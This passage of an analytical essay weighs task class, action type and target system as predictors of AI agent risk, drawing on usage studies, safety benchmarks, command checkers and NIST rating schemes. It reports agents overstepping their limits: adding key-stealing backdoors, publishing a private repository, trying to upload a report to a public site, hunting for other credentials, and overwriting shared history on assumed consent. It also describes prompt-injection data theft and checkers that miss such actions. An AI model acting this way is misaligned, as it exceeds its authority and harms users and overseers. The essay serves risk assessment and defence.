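"Coding" is a broad category, and a defender of task labels could reasonably ask for narrower ones, just as engineers responded to California's coarse road categories by describing operating conditions in more detail. A label like "repair the layout of a web page" might predict consequences far better than "coding" does.

Stein's study suggests how hard this would be. It used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. A language model assigned each tool to one of 12 broad clusters, then to one of about 400 narrower ones, and finally to one of 18,796 tasks. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees checked 100 tools each, and agreement at the broadest level was 78%. Stein found the lower levels less reliable and based the analysis of task domains on the 12 clusters. One reason was that many tools serve a wider range of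 work than any single O*NET task describes. This problem is worst for general-purpose tools, which are also the tools that make the original label uninformative.

Stein also tried to estimate stakes from occupations. O*NET surveys workers about how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances, and Stein applied those scores to the tools that support each occupation. But the tools in high-stakes occupations mostly handled the less consequential parts of the work. Medical tools could process images, for example, but not authorise prescriptions. An agent labelled "medicine" might therefore have lower stakes than its label suggests.

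The labels "process a medical image" and "authorise a prescription" would separate these cases, but only by naming an action and the thing it affects. Narrowing "coding" to "edit the web page's layout in a test copy" does the same. The more precisely a task label predicts consequences, the more it tends to describe the action type and target system. A precise label must also match what the agent can reach. PocketOS's agent was working on a staging task, which clearly identified the intended target, but its access token also worked on the live system.

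This reply would be true by definition if it counted every informative label as an action or target label. A task can still add information once the available actions and targets are fixed. Suppose two agents can read and delete rows in the same customer table, and one has the task of removing dormant accounts while the other writes a monthly sales report. The first is much more likely to delete the wrong customers, even though their permissions are identical.

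## What measurements show about risk across and within task classes

Two agents with identical permissions can differ in risk because of their tasks, but one pair of agents can't show whether task classes differ. Comparing classes requires counts of both harm and use. Britain can rank its roads by danger because it divides deaths by miles driven, but none of the main studies of agents has both counts. Some record what agents do in ordinary use without recording harm. Others provoke unsafe behaviour in tests without measuring how often the same situation comes up at work.

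### Nearly a million tool calls

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. Claude then scored each call in context for risk, from 1 (no consequences if the action went wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). This scale is closer to severity than to likelihood times severity, although Anthropic set no strict criteria for each level and relied on Claude's general judgement. Claude also scored autonomy, meaning how far the agent seemed to act without explicit human instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and calculated each cluster's mean scores.

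Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Cosmic, a software vendor that summarised the study on its blog, puts the share at 49.7%, followed by back-office automation at 9.1%. It lists finance and accounting at 4.0% and data analysis at 3.5%. The vast majority of actions were low-risk, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

The 0.8% is easy to misread. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which nobody can undo but which usually does no damage, so the figure isn't a rate of harm. It is also a rate per call, whereas companies approve agents for whole tasks. If a task took 50 calls and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be

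1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%

Real calls aren't independent. Irreversible actions probably cluster in jobs such as answering customers, which would lower the share of tasks that contain one. Still, a rate that looks negligible per call could affect a fair number of tasks.

Anthropic published ten clusters as examples of high average risk or high average autonomy. It did not assign them to task classes, but most are easy to assign from their descriptions.

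| Kind of work | What the agents were doing | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | Adding backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Software and IT | Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Software and IT | Security testing that steals credentials under a disguise | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Software and IT | Checking automatically that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |
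| Laboratory work | Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Healthcare | Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Emergency response | Responding to fires and giving fire-safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Finance | Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Office work | Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Office work | Watching email for urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |

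The four software clusters include both the highest and the lowest mean in the table. Among them, the cluster about stealing API keys, which let programs into a service much like passwords, scored 2.4 points above the one about deploying fixes. Deploying fixes scored closer to two clusters outside software, at 0.8 points below retrieving patient records and 1.4 points above trading cryptocurrency.

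This is suggestive, but the ten clusters are extremes, so they are weak evidence about typical work in any class. Comparing their averages is also unreliable, because a single cluster can reverse the result. The four software clusters average 3.5 and the other six average 3.1, which makes software look slightly riskier. Without the key-stealing cluster, the software average falls to 2.7.

The order could easily be reversed for software as a whole too. Half a million software calls must include many routine file edits, so a few backdoors would barely change their average risk. Anthropic expects risk to grow as agents spread to other industries, many of which "carry higher stakes than fixing a bug". This prediction about differences between classes could be correct even though the riskiest published cluster is in software.

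Supervision also varies within software work. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic's examples are editing a line of code and writing a compiler, respectively, both of which would count as coding on an approval form. The percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

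### How far to trust the scores

Anthropic treats its scores as comparative, so a score of 6.0 does not mean a cluster is twice as dangerous as one at 3.0. The means also don't show how scores vary within a cluster, which matters most for severe harm. A cluster with a mean of 3.6 could consist entirely of calls scored 3 or 4, or 71% of its calls could score 1 and 29% could score 10. The second case is probably uncommon because actions in a cluster are similar, but someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended would need to rule it out.

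Anthropic also had to judge each call separately, because it has no reliable way to link calls on the public API into sessions. Suppose an agent reads a settings file, copies part of it into a bug report, and then publishes the report. Each step looks routine, but together they can leak a password from the file. Judging calls separately would therefore bias the scores downwards in task classes with long chains of steps, probably including coding. Sampling individual calls also overweights long jobs, so a job with hundreds of file edits counts hundreds of times as much as one with a single payment.

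Some of the calls were probably not real work. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, in which a developer checks whether a model will misbehave, and it could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were ever executed. If the key-stealing cluster came from such evaluations, removing it would leave 3.6 as the highest software score in the table, below both patient records and laboratory chemicals. That would strengthen the evidence that task class predicts risk, unless the medical and laboratory calls were also simulated. To protect privacy, Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so unusual uses are missing from every class.

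The model that scores the runs is another source of error. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests agents in risky situations, compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of two human experts on a sample of 100 runs. Excluding runs that the experts considered failed attempts, the experts judged 90% unsafe and GPT-4.1 only 45%. GPT-4.1 tended to miss unsafe behaviour that the agent did not announce.

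An error of that size matters for comparing task classes mainly if it differs between them. In the same benchmark, the model judge, GPT-4.1, often missed unsafe actions in tasks involving security and credentials, and automatic checks of the final files and settings caught them. If Claude tended to miss similar risks, Anthropic's scores would understate the risk of software work in particular. This is only a reason for caution, because GPT-4.1 is a different model and was judging whole runs. Anthropic also checked its classifications against internal data where it could.

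### Stakes borrowed from occupations

Another way to estimate stakes is to use survey answers from people who already do the job. Stein used O\*NET's survey about the effects of workers' decisions, in which each occupation has a score from 0 to 100, and counted occupations below 50 as low-stakes and those above 75 as high-stakes.

Some of Stein's examples suggest considerable variation within IT work. A tool for testing software falls in the low band, one for building websites in the middle band, and one for managing permissions in a company's shared workspace in the high band. Software and IT account for 67% of all the tools, so an average for this class would combine very different jobs.

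These scores probably exaggerate how much more is at stake when an agent works in medicine than when it works in an office, because tools in high-stakes occupations mostly handle the less consequential parts of the job. Exceptions include published tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones, and companies may keep riskier tools private.

Stein plotted the stakes of each occupation against the number of action tools published for it, meaning tools that change something rather than just read or analyse. The fitted curve had an R² of about 0.03, so occupational stakes accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in the number of tools, measured on a logarithmic scale. Neither variable measures harm, so the result doesn't show how well an agent's occupation predicts the harm it does. If medical agents did a hundred times as much damage as clerical ones, the R² would still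 be 0.03 as long as developers had published the same tools.

The low R² shows that developers have published action tools with little relation to occupational stakes. Finance is the main exception, with many more tools than the overall pattern predicts. The number of tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This growth increases the opportunities for financial harm, but Stein states that the study does not measure risk directly.

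The study also measured how consistently people apply task labels. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between raters, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Among the people who checked Stein's classifications, it was 0.32 for a tool's broad task domain and 0.7 for whether the tool perceives, reasons or acts. A high kappa is harder to reach for task domain because two thirds of the tools belong to one domain, so two people guessing in the right proportions would agree almost half the time. Even so, two managers at a company that approves agents by task class might put the same agent in different classes. Mislabelling also makes any real difference in harm between classes harder to detect, so a weak correlation between class and harm would not prove that the classes are equally harmful.

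### Benchmarks mostly sort by harm

Benchmarks measure how agents behave when something can go wrong, which neither usage study does. But their designers create the dangerous situations, so the results don't show how often those situations arise in each task class. The equivalent for vehicles would be a test that estimates how often a vehicle hits a pedestrian who steps out in front of it, without measuring how many pedestrians step out on each type of road.

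Vijayvargiya and colleagues built 356 tasks in which agents use real tools, including a command line, a browser and a messaging system, on isolated copies of websites for sharing files and managing code. They tested seven models. Among runs in which the agent reached the dangerous point, the share that GPT-4.1 rated unsafe ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are out of date, but how the results vary is still informative.

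The benchmark reports results by kind of harm, tool and user intent, not by task class, but its individual tasks show that a single class can contain several kinds of harm. In a coding task, GPT-4o wrote a secret API key directly into a program. In another task, most of the models ran a script without inspecting it and so executed a hidden command to delete files. In a third, several models made a private code repository public because a fired employee asked them to. An approval form could describe all three as software work, but the harms are a security weakness, lost data and a breach of confidentiality.

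Unsafe behaviour varied less between tools than between models. Across models, it ranged from 59% to 75% in tasks that used the browser and from 45% to 70% in tasks that used messaging, so the ranges largely overlap. User intent had a larger effect on some models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks where the user was openly malicious and in 85.7% of those where the user meant no harm. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to refuse bad requests but not to notice dangers in innocent ones. The tasks also differed between the two groups, so intent may not explain the whole gap. The rate for users who meant no harm is more worrying for most companies, because their staff rarely try to cause harm.

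*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases, 250 for each of eight kinds of harm. No agent behaved safely in more than 60% of cases. Excluding the category of producing harmful text, which involves no tools, the average share of safe responses ranged from 15.6% for spreading unsafe information to 37.7% for loss of property, a gap of 22 percentage points. Within the physical harm category alone, the share ranged from 11.2% for one of the smallest models to 69.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gap was 58 points, so knowing the model would have been more useful than knowing the kind of harm for predicting whether an agent behaved safely.

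Safety also varied widely with the type of mistake being tested. The agents were safe in 63.3% of cases that tested whether they would give a tool the wrong settings, but in only 12.5% of those that tested whether they would use a tool with known problems. An agent could make either mistake while coding, analysing data or booking a trip.

Other researchers should be able to recalculate this benchmark's scores by task class, since Zhang and colleagues released it publicly and each test case lists its simulated environments, such as email, a database or traffic control. There are 349 environments, though, so each has fewer than six cases on average. Because the designers wrote cases specifically to provoke failures, the recalculated scores would compare how well agents handle danger in each class, but not how often danger arises there.

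*SafeAgent* (2025) compares task domains. In health, Qwen2.5 had a safety score of 5.6% and Llama3.1-70b had 13.3%. But the paper assigns each test to a domain according to its main set of tools, so the low health scores could reflect those tools as much as the medical subject. A comparison of task classes would have to give agents the same tools in each class.

Risk is easier to compare within a task class than across classes. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tests seven agents only on assistance with everyday life. Averaged over all tasks, attack success rates ranged from 25% for the least vulnerable agent to 60% for the most vulnerable, more than a twofold difference under the same task label. Comparing these results with those from a coding benchmark wouldn't isolate the effect of task class, because the attacks, difficulty and scoring would also differ.

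### Developers' own tests of destructive actions

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that reckless and destructive actions were substantially less common than with Opus 4.7. Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes that model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and reports that it still sometimes takes such actions.

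Moving an agent approved for coding from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 could therefore change its hazards even though its task class stays the same. Road type has the same limitation, since a motorway's crash record depends partly on who is driving, but a company can replace its agent's model in an afternoon, far faster than a country's drivers could change. Anyone reporting a measured rate of harm for a task class would need to name the model it came from.

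The Mythos 5 card offers a little evidence about whether models keep their safety ranking across different kinds of work. Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on safety tests for both coding and computer use, where an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen. If that pattern held more widely, a company could learn something about an agent's safety in one class from its record in another. But these tests concern malicious attacks, so they may be a poor guide to accidental deletion.

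The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has the same problem. Anthropic's summary of the agent safety tests in that card lists malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, automated influence operations, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Good results on all of these would be reassuring about criminals and hostile websites, but a shop still wouldn't know whether the agent might delete its database while trying to fix a bug.

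### The data that would settle it

To compare task classes properly, an analyst would need a record of completed tasks, including the uneventful ones. For each task, the record would list the class assigned beforehand, the model, the agent's permissions, what it did to which systems, and what any resulting harm cost to repair. The analyst could then calculate the average harm per task in each class and how widely outcomes vary within it. If coding agents did more damage than data-analysis agents, the analyst would need the permissions data to check whether this was simply because companies give them more access.

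It takes many tasks to show that disasters are rare. If n independent tasks pass without a disaster, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that a class has fewer than one disaster in 10,000 tasks therefore takes about 30,000 tasks without one. OpenAgentSafety has 356 tasks, so a run with no disasters would only show that the rate is below about one in 119, even if those tasks were typical of ordinary work.

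Anthropic already has enough data to show whether Claude rates some task classes as riskier than others and how much their scores overlap. By Cosmic's figures, Anthropic's sample includes about 35,000 data-analysis calls and almost half a million software calls, so sampling error in either class's average risk score would be tiny. The post gives risk by cluster and the number of calls by domain, but not risk by domain. Publishing each domain's average score and its share of calls above a high score, such as 8, would allow the comparison, though only of risk scores and not of actual damage.

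Measuring damage requires following a task from start to finish, which Anthropic can do in Claude Code, its own product. Its later analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, which would be enough to detect fairly rare outcomes. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering, so the data could show how much damage varies among coding tasks and would provide little basis for comparison with other task classes.

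Even a record of the whole session may not show the harm. A faulty delivery charge might show up only weeks later in the shop's accounts, where Anthropic couldn't see it. The companies that deploy agents are much better placed to record such losses, but they have little incentive to publish them. In a submission on AI agent security, Anthropic called for better measurement infrastructure and for sharing empirical data across the industry. None of the usage studies or benchmarks described above reports harm per completed task by task class.

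These data will also need regular updates. Stein found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. If agents in a task class mostly read data when their harm rate is measured but mostly change things a year later, that rate could be badly out of date.

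## Action type as a predictor of risk

An agent can take different actions within the same task class, so one alternative is to predict risk from the type of action. A deletion can lose data and a payment can reach the wrong person, whatever the agent's task. Classifying actions is also practical because software can inspect each tool call before running it. Only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so a checker that reliably identified those could let nearly all calls proceed without interruption.

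### Three ways to divide actions

The simplest division of actions is between reading and writing. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) classifies every tool call as a read, which queries a database, or a write, which changes it. The paper uses this distinction to build simulated environments for training agents, not to rate risk. It checks most practice tasks by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. Reads leave the database unchanged, so for tasks that consist only of reads it compares the sequence of calls instead. For the same reason, a company that looked for harm by checking its database for changes would notice a deleted customer table but not a copied one.

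Writes that otherwise look alike can differ in how easily they can be undone. Programmers usually keep their files under version control, which stores earlier versions. If an agent deletes a file with a stored version, restoring it takes about a minute. If the user wrote the file this morning and hasn't stored it yet, they lose a morning's work. Some effects also compound, so they get harder to undo over time. Participants in NIST's workshop listed this as a separate question about a tool's risk.

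The last division is between internal and external effects. An internal effect stays within systems the company controls, so its staff can usually inspect and repair the damage. An external effect, such as an email or a payment, reaches people who may not help reverse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it. Both attempts were file uploads, but only the second would have exposed the report to strangers.

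### The two NIST taxonomies

In August 2025 NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, published two taxonomies of agents' tools. The first sorts tools by function. Perception tools, such as a database or internet search, give the model information about its environment. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and memory, help it work something out. Action tools affect the environment directly, and include tools for running code, logging in to accounts, making phone calls and moving a robotic arm.

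These categories are useful for telling customers what an agent can do, but they are broad. "Running code" includes both interpreters isolated in a sandbox and tools that operate directly on files. A mistake that might affect nothing of value in a sandbox could delete a year of accounts if made by a tool with direct access to the files.

The second taxonomy sorts tools by what they may change and by whether the agent works in a trusted environment. NIST gives an example system for each combination:

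| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering questions from stored documents | Using one application through its own interface | Coding in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Researching a topic on the web | Using a browser | Operating a whole computer |

This comes closer to risk, but "trusted" describes the resources the agent uses, such as a company's own documents as opposed to the open internet. It indicates how likely an attacker is to have planted something in those resources, but not how much damage the agent could do. For example, a coding agent in a trusted repository might have the password to a live database. NIST offers this taxonomy as an aid to risk assessment, to be used alongside specific knowledge of the deployment.

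"Read only" may also describe how people normally use a tool rather than what it allows. Web research is listed as read only, but a page that accepts search terms can sometimes accept instructions too, as in the Medicare break-in.

### Tools that declare their own type

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the agent's own software, called the client, calls them. The server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, which the protocol's maintainers explain in a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026):

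- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool doesn't change its environment. The default is no.
- `destructiveHint` means that the tool's changes may be destructive, as opposed to only adding something. The default is yes.
- `idempotentHint` means that the client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. The default is no.
- `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with external entities, such as websites. The default is yes.

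A client should therefore assume the highest risk from a tool that declares no hints. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to these hints in the current specification, dated 28 July 2026.

Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool without asking but show a warning before a destructive one. But a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, therefore says clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. Many servers also provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

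Even accurate hints can mislead, because they describe the tool and not the particular call. A command line can both list files and delete them, so a server that labels it accurately has to declare it destructive. The user then gets the same warning for a harmless listing as for a deletion, and will probably stop reading the warnings. The maintainers' interest group is considering whether software should evaluate some hints when the tool is called.

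The four hints also don't cover whether someone can undo an action. A server could truthfully declare its email tool non-destructive because sending an email only adds a message, even though nobody can take the email back. A tool that moves files to a recycle bin might count as destructive, although the user can restore them in seconds. `openWorldHint` would flag the email tool only as external.

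### Classifying one delete command

For a general-purpose tool, a checker has to classify each call separately. Suppose the online shop's coding agent wants to clear the cache, a folder of temporary page copies that the shop can rebuild, and issues this command:

`rm -rf "$CACHE_DIR"/*`

A checker could classify it in four steps.

1. **Parse the command.** The program is `rm`. The options `-rf` tell it to include folders and skip confirmation. The target is everything inside a folder whose name is in the variable `CACHE_DIR`.
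2. **Identify the operation.** `rm` deletes files. This step is easy here, but an agent could also delete files with a Python script or with an option of the search program `find`, so a list of program names isn't enough.
3. **Resolve the arguments.** If the variable contains `/srv/shop/cache`, the command empties that folder. If that folder is actually a link to the customers' uploaded photos, it deletes the photos. If the variable is empty, the target becomes `/*`, and the command tries to delete everything on the machine.
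4. **Judge reversibility.** The shop rebuilds its cache automatically, so losing it means a few minutes of slow pages. The photos return only if someone has a backup.

The command's text is identical in all three cases, so knowing that the action is a deletion is almost no help in predicting the damage. The damage depends on the value of a variable, whether one folder links to another, and whether a backup exists.

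Commands are also harder to parse than they look. *QuoteBench* (2026) tests language models on 56 small command-line tasks, most of which include quotation marks, leading dashes or other characters that can change what a command does. Between 23% and 47% of the failed runs still returned a success code. An agent that relied on that code could empty the wrong folder and report success.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a checker that automates the first three steps for a single command. It gives the command four scores between 0 and 1: for the operation, for the files or folders it affects, for resemblance to known dangerous patterns, and for risky structure, such as passing a download straight to a program that runs it. It then combines them:

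risk score = 0.3 × operation + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

The checker allows commands that score below 0.15 and blocks those that score 0.35 or above. Between these thresholds, it blocks a command if one of the signals is strong enough and otherwise leaves the decision to a language model. In one example, an agent copies a folder of finished code to another machine. The operation scores 0.40, the pattern 0.75 and the other two signals 0, for a combined score of 0.345, just below the blocking threshold. The language model correctly allows the copy. Reversibility has no score of its own and appears only in the language model's instructions, which restrict approval to routine, reversible actions.

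### How often checkers get it wrong

Liu and colleagues tested their checker on 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous. It caught 76% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 0.9% of the safe ones. Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, so the researchers also calculated what would happen if only 1% were dangerous. In 10,000 commands, the checker would catch 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 safe ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes.

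They also removed one score at a time from the version that doesn't use a language model. Detection fell from 76% to 42% without the operation score, and to 53% without the path score. This is good evidence that knowing what a command does and knowing where it acts both help detection, but weak evidence about which helps more. The operation score already includes some information about the target, since it has a separate class for writing to sensitive system folders. They had also tuned the thresholds with all four scores present, so removing any of them could push dangerous commands below the threshold.

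Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates from real work for auto mode, which uses a language model to decide whether Claude Code may take an action without asking the user. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, nearly all of which were presumably harmless. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

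In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. This suggests that recognising a dangerous type of action is easier than deciding whether it is acceptable in a particular situation, and that the second task causes more of the errors.

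In a later experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for permission. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, while auto mode blocked 937 and missed 11%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Still, the gap is large enough that human approval looks like a poor substitute for classifying actions.

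Auto mode does much worse when the danger isn't clear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of a stress test, reports results for 253 actions in tasks that placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. These cases are deliberately difficult, so the figures don't estimate error rates in ordinary use. But they fit the pattern in Anthropic's own data that errors increase when acceptable and unacceptable actions look alike.

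### Reads, sequences and delayed harm

Reading is the clearest case where a supposedly safe type of action can cause serious harm. Liu and colleagues allow for this in their path score. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10 and writing to it scores 0.70, but for a file of secret keys, both score 0.85. In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, an agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. Each search only read data, but a successful one could have given the agent access intended for a different job.

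Actions that are acceptable individually can also be harmful in combination. The programmer Simon Willison identifies three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent find and send out private data. The Model Context Protocol post mentions a demonstration that used a malicious calendar event, a calendar tool and a tool for running code. An email search tool may therefore be safe in one session and dangerous in another, depending on the agent's other tools.

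A checker that examines one action at a time can't detect this reliably. Liu and colleagues say their checker doesn't cover sequences such as downloading a file, making it executable and then running it, although each step still has to pass the check. Anthropic's classifier also receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, so it classifies a short history rather than an action type. It treats commands joined on one line as a single action, and if the agent writes a script and later runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does.

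Delayed harm is even harder to predict from the action type. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without calling the classifier, because the user can review the edits through version control. This is reasonable for the files themselves, but reverting an edit doesn't undo the effects the code had while it was live. If an edit mistakenly added €2 to every delivery charge on the live site of a shop that takes 500 orders a day, restoring the old formula would take a minute whenever someone noticed. After three days, though, the shop would also owe 1,500 refunds, and some of those customers might not come back.

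A checker could instead intervene at deployment. Anthropic's default rules block deployments to live systems unless an exception or the user's request allows them. But a rule based on action type can't distinguish good code from faulty code, because deploying either is the same type of action. The rule can force a pause, during which someone still has to find the fault. If the company automatically deploys every change that passes its tests, the agent may never take a separate deployment action that would trigger the rule.

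### When an action is unsafe only in context

Safety engineers have a method that deals with this directly. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, a control action is a command that a controller gives to the process it controls. No control action is unsafe in itself. The analyst has to state the context in which it would lead to a hazard, and looks for four ways this can happen. They are easy to apply to an agent that is moving a shop's delivery addresses from an old table to a new one:

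- **The agent doesn't act when it should.** It leaves an address in the old table after the customer has asked the shop to erase it.
- **The agent acts when it shouldn't.** It deletes the old table from a live database that has no backup, while another program still needs the table.
- **The agent acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.** It deletes the old table before copying the addresses.
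- **The action stops too soon or goes on too long.** The copying stops halfway, and some orders have no address.

A list of dangerous action types mainly helps with the second item. It can't help with the first, because there is no tool call to inspect. The third involves a deletion that would have been correct ten minutes later, so the action type alone doesn't show the error. The list is also unlikely to flag the fourth, where the action is only a copy.

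*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic checkers can use context of this kind. Each of its 50 scenarios keeps an operation fixed, including details such as the amount and recipient of a payment, and changes only the evidence about whether the agent has permission. For example, a refund might be allowed while a manager's delegation is active but forbidden after the manager withdraws it. Half of the contexts permit the operation and half forbid it, so a checker that looked only at the action would do no better than chance.

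Of the eight checkers tested on 160 cases, two made no mistakes. Another, designed to screen text for harmful content, approved all 80 permitted operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. On a separate set of 1,215 access requests, the best of three checkers was right 99.1% of the time and the worst 69.4%. A capable model can therefore use context, at least when someone has written down the relevant facts for it. An agent about to delete a folder often has no such summary. Permission is also only part of the context that matters for risk, since a user can authorise a deletion without realising that it will destroy the only copy.

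Action type is still useful because it indicates which facts an analyst should look for. For a payment, the important facts are the amount and the recipient, and for a read they are how sensitive the data are and who will see them. Action type therefore predicts the kind of harm (lost data, lost money or exposure) fairly well, but it predicts severity much less well. Depending on what the agent deletes, a deletion can cause anything from a few minutes of slow pages to the loss of a company's only customer records.

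## Target system as a predictor of risk

If the damage from a deletion depends so heavily on what the agent deletes, it makes sense to try predicting risk from the target system. The systems an agent can affect limit the damage it can do. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes how Anthropic's security team uses this idea. One of the four questions the team asks about a proposed agent is about its blast radius, or how far the damage would spread if the agent misbehaved. Clinton, a deputy head of security there, estimates this by multiplying scope (one file or the whole organisation) by severity. The other three questions are about what the agent reads, what actions it can take and whether anyone can see what it did, so the team doesn't rely on the target alone.

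### What makes a target consequential

The more sensitive a system's data is, the more harm a leak can do. A shop loses nothing if an agent publishes its opening hours, but publishing its customers' home addresses could put them in danger.

The number of systems that depend on a target affects risk separately from the sensitivity of its data. A table of prices contains no secrets, but if the website, the invoices and the tax return all use it, one wrong entry creates three sets of errors. A login service may store very little data and still stop an entire company when it fails. The US cybersecurity agency CISA advises infrastructure operators to identify their critical customers, including military and lifeline services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

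Some systems also control physical equipment. If an agent opens the wrong valve at a water treatment plant, restoring the plant's software won't undo any harm to people who have already drunk the water.

Backups limit the damage from deleted or altered data, but their quality varies. A shop that takes 500 orders a day could lose all 500 if it backs up nightly, or about 21 if hourly. The backup also has to survive whatever destroyed the original, and someone should have tried restoring from it. For this reason, CISA recommends rehearsing recovery, including a switch to manual operation.

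### Rating two databases under FIPS 199

US federal agencies have a standard method for rating most of this. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, considers three kinds of loss:

- **Confidentiality:** someone discloses information without authorisation.
- **Integrity:** someone modifies or destroys it without authorisation.
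- **Availability:** people can't get to the information or use the system.

An agency rates the potential impact of each loss as low, moderate or high. A low rating means the agency could still perform its primary functions, though noticeably less well, and any other harm would be minor. A moderate rating means its effectiveness would fall significantly or people would suffer significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury. A high rating means it would be unable to perform one or more primary functions, or the loss could kill someone.

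For each kind of loss, a system gets the highest rating of any information it holds. NIST gives the example of a power plant whose control system holds sensor readings and routine office records. The office records are rated low for every kind of loss, but the sensor readings are rated high for integrity and availability, so the system is too. The plant's managers also raise the system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate, because a leak could reveal how the system works.

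A companion guide from NIST suggests starting ratings for a patient database. Integrity is high because a wrong or missing record could lead to the wrong treatment and kill a patient. Confidentiality starts at low, which is surprising for medical data, but the guide allows a moderate rating where the records are private. Availability is low because most care can tolerate a reasonable delay, although urgent care can raise it to moderate or high. The ratings are still current, as NIST's *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026) lists the guide's appendices as a newly released dataset.

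A test database filled with invented patients would rate low for all three losses. However, developers sometimes fill test databases with copies of real records. Such a copy would still rate low for integrity, since no doctor treats anyone from it, but moderate for confidentiality, like the live database. The label "test" therefore predicts the harm from a deletion well but the harm from a leak poorly.

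These ratings don't account for backups. In the companion guide, NIST bases the availability rating on the mission and its data, "not on the time required to re-establish access". A hospital that could restore its database in ten minutes would start from the same ratings as one that couldn't restore it at all, so anyone using the ratings for agents would have to assess recovery separately.

### Changing the target, then the action

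The table applies the method to five targets. The two test databases have the illustrative ratings just described, and the ratings for the other three follow NIST's examples and guidance.

| Target | Leak | Alteration or destruction | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test database, invented patients | Low | Low | Low |
| Test database, copy of real records | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Live patient database | Moderate | High | Low (higher for urgent care) |
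| Power plant control system | Moderate | High | High |
| Sensitive investigation files | High | Moderate | Moderate |

Suppose an agent deletes the patient table. The impact is low in either test database, because developers lose some time, but high in the live database, because doctors could lose records of allergies and current medicines. The action is the same in each case, so the difference in impact is due entirely to the target.

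Even if the target is always the live patient database, the losses range as widely as before. An agent that looks up a patient's next appointment for a receptionist causes no loss, since the receptionist is allowed to see it. One that emails the records to a stranger causes a moderate loss, and one that changes the recorded doses causes a high one.

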